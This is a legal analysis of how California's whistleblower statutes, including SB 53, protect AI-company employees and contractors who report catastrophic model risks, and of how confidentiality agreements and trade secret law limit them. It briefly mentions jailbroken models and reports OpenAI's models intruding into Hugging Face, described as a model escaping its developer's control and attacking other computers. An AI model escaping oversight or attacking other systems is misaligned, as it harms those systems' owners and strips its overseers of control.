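Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco finds that its new model gives expert-level help in releasing a pathogen, and that one attack could kill several hundred people. The company plans to release the model anyway.

If a safety evaluator who ran the tests reports the risk to the Attorney General and the company fires her for it, she has a claim under section 1107.1 without having to identify a law the company broke. She is a covered employee because assessing this kind of risk is her job, and her test results give her reasonable cause. Section 1102.5 did not cover this situation before 2026.

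A product engineer who builds the app's payment page reads the same results in a shared document. He is probably not a covered employee, so a letter describing only the danger would not protect him. He can report a violation under section 1102.5 if the published framework rules out releasing a model with such results, or if the company has told the public that its tests found nothing serious. If the company has followed a weak framework and said nothing false, he has no violation to report. His best option may be to persuade the evaluator to write a letter.

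Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect a contracted tester who is the first to find a problem, unless she can show that she is legally an employee. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but in her case no incident has occurred yet, and the right to report does not stop the company from ending her contract.

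Suppose the evaluator expects 40 deaths. If that is the most an attack could cause, the deaths alone fall short of the threshold, but serious injuries also count, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would pass it. If 40 is an average, deaths alone could be enough. For example, a one-in-five chance of 200 deaths averages 40, and a court could well call that a material risk of more than 50 deaths.

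If a terrorist directs the attack, the evaluator is still protected, because the weapons category does not require the model to act alone. But if a criminal gang directs the model in a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, the attack has human supervision and falls outside the cyberattack category, regardless of how many patients die. The evaluator could argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control, but that phrase more naturally describes a model acting against the wishes of the people using it.

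### Criticisms and replies

The Institute for Law & AI thinks "covered employee" could mean only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risk, or it could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident. It expects that most staff whose work relates to safety are covered, but a court may have to decide. An employee near the boundary therefore has to decide whether to report without being sure she is protected.

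Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower definition to the Public Press. He said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the companies had real concerns about trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit who receives reports. SB 53 already does that, and it also exempts covered employees' reports to the Attorney General from the public records law. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to exclude the contracted tester, who already knows them and would be sending them to the same office. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and Koch, argues that outside evaluators are the best placed to oversee models because they don't have the same conflicts of interest as insiders.

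Critics also think the threshold will deter employees from reporting. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, because the law requires reasonable cause to believe, not proof. But it is still hard to estimate casualties from something that has never happened, and New York's law sets no minimum number.

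The Public Press makes the stronger claim that SB 53 usually protects employees only after harm has occurred, but the text does not support this. Section 1107.1(a)(1) covers activities that "pose" a danger, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that may happen. The article seems to treat the list of critical safety incidents, three of which require harm, as a list of what employees may report. That list determines who is a covered employee and what the company must report. Wiener told the newspaper that the law protects employees who speak up "before or after" harm occurs, which is correct for covered employees. The criticism fits the product engineer better, since a company usually has no incident to report until someone has been hurt.

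Wiener called SB 53 a "very bold new step" because it protects reports about safety practices that may be lawful. New York's statute shows that this protection was not new to whistleblower law, though it was new for AI companies in California. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the bill needlessly rewrote whistleblower law for one industry, arguing that section 6310 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected people who report dangers. Section 6310 covers workplace safety and Sarbanes-Oxley covers shareholder fraud, so neither would have helped the evaluator.

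Like section 1102.5, SB 53 doesn't protect workers who go to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent. The official recipients therefore matter more, but it is unclear what they can do. Luskin doubts that "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The Attorney General can pass a report on to other officials, and a report of danger may also reveal that the company made a false statement or violated its framework, which would be grounds to sue. Otherwise, the company could release the model on schedule even if the evaluator had reported the danger properly.

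Ganz and Koch see some hope in what the law requires of the state, and report that the Attorney General's office announced it was hiring an AI expert. They also cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents, so the result is weak evidence about AI workers in general.

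### The law in December 2026

It is still uncertain which companies SB 53 covers, because its definition of a frontier developer depends on computing power, which outsiders often have to estimate. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is almost certainly out of date. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it described itself as a company that SB 53 would govern.

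It is hard to tell whether anyone has used the new protection. Reports to the Attorney General are confidential in practice, and the first anonymized annual summary is not due until 2027. A dispute could also end in a private settlement.

The first big test of SB 53's incident rules was the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover it. An evaluator who had foreseen the intrusion would have had only a partial case for whistleblower protection. A model that escapes its developer's control and attacks another company's computers fits the listed kinds of conduct, but she would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed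 the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

The whistleblower sections seem unchanged so far. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer California laws, both about AI auditors, and neither requires a developer to accept an audit. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further measures by November 16, including mandatory outside verification and wider incident reporting. More outside verification would put more people in the contracted tester's position.

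In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat basic parts of SB 53 as still undecided, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how the state should sort incident reports. They say California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Employees' reports are one way to get that information when a company does not disclose it.

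The federal government could still undo some of this. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the U.S. Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws, and Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one, and a draft bill to preempt state AI laws appeared in June 2026. Moses still listed SB 53 as current law in mid-November.

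If a court or Congress removed only the duties in the Business and Professions Code to publish frameworks and report incidents, the product engineer would lose the most, because he would have no breach to report. The evaluator's protection is in the Labor Code and might survive, depending on the wording of the decision or statute. Section 1102.5 would be harder to remove because it applies to every industry and does not mention AI.

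## How confidentiality agreements and trade secret law limit reporting

A ban on retaliation protects workers less if they have promised to keep quiet or cannot explain the problem without revealing a trade secret. AI companies often require staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid sharing confidential information. Some have also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticizing the company, even based on public facts. The best-known examples are the agreements OpenAI gave departing employees until 2024.

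### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's agreements barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the May 17, 2024, Vox article that made the terms public. Employees who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. AIWI reports that this seems to have been OpenAI's practice since 2017.

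Outsiders learned of the terms because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that he risked losing about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was 85 percent of his family's net worth. His refusal kept him free to criticize OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

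Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the Vox article. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents later leaked to Vox tied equity to silence and bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed, which would mean Kokotajlo kept his. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also released most former staff from their promise not to criticize it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

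The release covered criticism, not confidential information. The Right to Warn letter, published less than two weeks later, still complained about confidentiality agreements.

### The complaint to the SEC

That summer, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the agreements. They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement." The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

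Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) describes the letter that the whistleblowers' lawyer sent to the SEC's chair on July 1. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred employees from telling the SEC about securities violations, made them waive any right to a whistleblower award, and required the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI had already promised reforms, but the SEC has punished companies that corrected their contracts. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, it sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to change the wording.

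Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1, asking for the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations since 2023, and the number of employees who had asked permission to speak to federal authorities. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. This lack of disclosure is weak evidence of whether the agreements were lawful, since the SEC can look into a complaint and drop it without announcing it.

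Even a clear victory would have been limited in scope, because Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not help an employee who wanted to tell California's Attorney General about a dangerous model.

### Whether section 1102.5 reaches contracts

Section 1102.5(a) bans any "rule, regulation, or policy" that blocks protected reports, but it does not mention contracts. An early version of SB 53 used the same phrase, and the Institute for Law & AI concluded that the phrase there probably would not cover an individual non-disclosure agreement that did not result from a broader company policy.

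A form that every new employee signs looks a lot like a policy, and so do exit papers that a company has used for years, such as OpenAI's. It is less clear that a severance deal is a policy when one departing researcher negotiates it through a lawyer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids this question for employees of listed companies by stating that they cannot waive its protection through any "agreement, policy form, or condition of employment".

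A contract that subdivision (a) does not cover may still be unenforceable. California courts can refuse to enforce a term if a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), a securities agent had recommended unsuitable investments and agreed to return an investor's money only if the investor did not tell regulators. The investor later wrote to the agent's employer. The agent lost his job, faced an investigation and sued the investor for breach of contract. The California Court of Appeal refused to enforce the clause, even though it was part of a private settlement and not a company policy.

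### Erhart v. BofI

The employment case that tested these arguments most fully involved Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego. He had signed an agreement not to disclose confidential information without the bank's written permission. In early 2015 he contacted the SEC because he believed the bank had withheld information in its response to a subpoena, and he later gave documents to the bank's main federal regulator. He also emailed bank files to himself and, for safekeeping, sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers.

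The bank dismissed him that June. He sued in October, and the bank's share price fell 30 percent after *The New York Times* reported the suit. Days later the bank countersued, accusing him of breach of contract and computer crime, among other things.

In the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant accepted that the bank had good reasons to want its agreement enforced, including its trade secrets and its customers' privacy. Against these she weighed the policy of protecting whistleblowers, which she found in section 1102.5 and several federal laws. She applied the test separately to each thing Erhart had done:

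- The bank could not enforce the agreement against his reports to the SEC and the bank's regulator.
- The files he took were a harder question, on which courts disagree. One had refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents in case they proved useful. Another had protected whistleblowers who took only documents relevant to the alleged fraud.
- Leaks to the press had no protection. Money Laundering Watch's *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017) explains that if the bank proved he had leaked, which he denied, the whistleblower laws would not excuse the breach of contract.

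Erhart won at trial in 2022. The Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2023) records that the jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims, including breach of contract. The jury also found that the bank had violated section 1102.5, and awarded him $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), and Law360's *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025) reports that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

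The 2017 ruling could help an AI worker who reports a crime to a regulator, but it does not bind California's courts. The Ninth Circuit's decision is not precedent either, and it did not address the confidentiality agreement. California courts have also said that judges should void a contract only when the case is "free from doubt". Before 2026, an employee who reported a danger that broke no law would have struggled to meet that standard, because the state policy in section 1102.5 concerns reports of violations.

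### Why an unenforceable agreement can still silence people

Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit can deter an employee from reporting even if the company would lose. Erhart won, but more than ten years passed between his first call to the SEC and the end of the appeals. The bank also sued his mother and his former girlfriend.

A threat to equity is more direct, because the company may be able to cancel a worker's shares without going to court, and she would then have to sue to recover them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a whistleblower recover lost equity, but they want statutes to make this explicit.

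Equity can discourage people from speaking even if nobody threatens to take it away. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from talking up the company's value. A colleague with several years of shares has more reason to protect that value, even if her contract allows her to speak.

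### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and training methods are obvious candidates. A company could argue that unpublished test results also qualify, because a competitor could learn from them. Trade secret law applies even to someone who never signed a confidentiality agreement, and a person who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can be sued or criminally charged.

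Under subdivision (g), section 1102.5 does not apply to employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information". This exception can be read two ways. Under a broad reading, an engineer who reports a crime to a prosecutor loses the section's protection if her report contains a trade secret. Under a narrow reading, the company may punish her for revealing the secret but not for reporting the crime. If the company dismissed her, it would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done so just for revealing the secret.

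The 2017 Erhart ruling gives the narrow reading some indirect support. Judge Bashant thought that some of the files Erhart took, such as a strategic plan, were probably trade secrets, but she refused to enforce the confidentiality agreement against his reports to the government. However, that part of her ruling did not interpret subdivision (g), and it addressed whether the bank could sue him, not whether it could fire him. Employees can often avoid the question by leaving trade secrets out of their reports. For example, an employee can report that the company lied about its safety tests without attaching the code it used to run them.

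Federal law is clearer on lawsuits. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity covers contractors, so it would help the contracted tester if she suspected a crime. But it does not protect against dismissal. If a court adopted the broad reading of subdivision (g), an engineer could be safe from a trade secret suit and still have no claim under section 1102.5 for losing her job.

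The California Labor Code's *Section 232.5* (2023) forbids employers to make employees sign away the right to disclose information about working conditions, or to punish them for disclosing it. It doesn't restrict who may receive the information, so it can protect a conversation with a journalist, which neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 does. However, it does not permit employees to reveal "proprietary information", which includes more than trade secrets.

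The distinction between working conditions and proprietary information could matter in a rushed launch. Grassley's letter cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI hurried its safety tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to meet a launch date. A tester who told a reporter that her team had worked through several nights would be describing working conditions. If she also told the reporter what the tests found, the company would call that proprietary information, probably with good reason.

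### What SB 53 changed for contracts

SB 53 removed the doubt about the word "policy", but only for covered employees, the staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1107.1(a), in the text on FindLaw, bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents covered employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 to one of the listed recipients. Section 1107.1(b) forbids contracts that prevent them from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5.

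Subdivision (a) forbids both entering into a contract and enforcing one, so it should defeat an agreement that an evaluator signed in 2023. Subdivision (b) mentions only entering into a contract, so an older agreement that stops her from reporting, say, tax fraud may fall outside it. She would then have to rely on public policy, as Erhart did. The trade secret problem may also remain under subdivision (b), because a company could argue that a report containing a trade secret is not "protected under Section 1102.5."

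It is also unclear how far the new rules help former employees. An evaluator who signs an exit agreement on her last day is still a covered employee when she signs. If she signs a month later in return for severance pay, the company could argue that she is not covered because she is no longer responsible for assessing or managing risk. Ganz and Koch recommend that AI whistleblower laws explicitly cover former employees.

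SB 53 did not change the contract rules for the product engineer who works on the payment page. He can still argue that his non-disclosure agreement is a policy under section 1102.5(a), or that it violates public policy. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers like him clearer protection, because no contract could waive the rights it creates.

### A lawful danger that involves a trade secret

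Suppose the company in the pathogen example has broken no law and the safety evaluator cannot explain the danger to the Attorney General without describing a secret training method. Whether she can safely disclose the method is an open question.

Section 1107.1 favors her because it contains no exception for trade secrets, although the Legislature had written one into both sections 1102.5 and 232.5. SB 53 also exempts reports like hers from public records law, which suggests that lawmakers expected some of them to contain sensitive information. If the company fired her or tried to enforce her non-disclosure agreement, she would have a strong argument that it had violated section 1107.1.

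A trade secret lawsuit would be harder to defend against. The federal immunity would not protect her because it covers reports of a suspected violation of law, and she suspects none. The company could sue her under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and a California statute cannot bar a federal claim. She could reply that a confidential report to the state's chief law enforcement officer did the company no harm and is not the kind of disclosure trade secret law is meant to punish. A judge might well agree, but she would have to litigate an untested question. Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower laws grant immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure, which would close this gap if Congress adopted it.

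Until then, she is safest seeing a lawyer before she writes to the Attorney General. The immunity covers a confidential disclosure to a lawyer to investigate a suspected violation, and the lawyer may find one. If the company has departed from its published safety framework or made a false statement about the model's risks, she can report that as a violation of SB 53. The word "solely" still creates a risk, since a company could argue that a report mainly about the danger had a second purpose.

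### What the companies now promise

Company policies matter most for disclosures that the statutes don't cover, especially public criticism. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which it expanded in January 2026. According to AIWI, the policy states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI criticizes the policy for not making clear whether the people who handle reports are independent of the company's lawyers and executives. It also objects that OpenAI could use attorney-client privilege to keep an internal investigation out of a later lawsuit.

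Anthropic had put similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had been removing these terms since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones. He added that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had. By January 2026 Anthropic had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish the full text.

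The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on whether they have said publicly that confidentiality agreements cannot block safety reports. AIWI cites January 2026 scores of 10 out of 10 for Anthropic, 7 each for OpenAI and Google, and 0 each for Meta and xAI. A zero means that the company has disclosed no such protection, which does not establish that its contracts block safety reports.

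The table sets out the position of a frontier developer's employee in California who makes one of four disclosures.

| Disclosure | What protects the speaker | What a contract can still forbid |
|---|---|---|
| A violation of law, reported to a state agency | Section 1102.5 against retaliation; federal immunity from trade secret claims if the report is confidential and solely about the violation | Probably not the report itself, but perhaps taking more files than it needs; trade secrets remain a risk to her job |
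| A lawful catastrophic danger, reported to the Attorney General | Section 1107.1, if she is a covered employee; otherwise only an uncertain public policy argument | For a covered employee, not the report, although a trade secret lawsuit remains possible; for others, disclosure of confidential information |
| The same danger, described to a journalist | Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53; section 232.5 covers only what she says about working conditions | Disclosure of any confidential information about the model or its tests |
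| Criticism based on public facts, after leaving | No need for a whistleblower law if she signed no non-disparagement agreement; if she did, mainly the company's promise not to enforce it | Most public criticism, if she signed such an agreement and the company has not released her |
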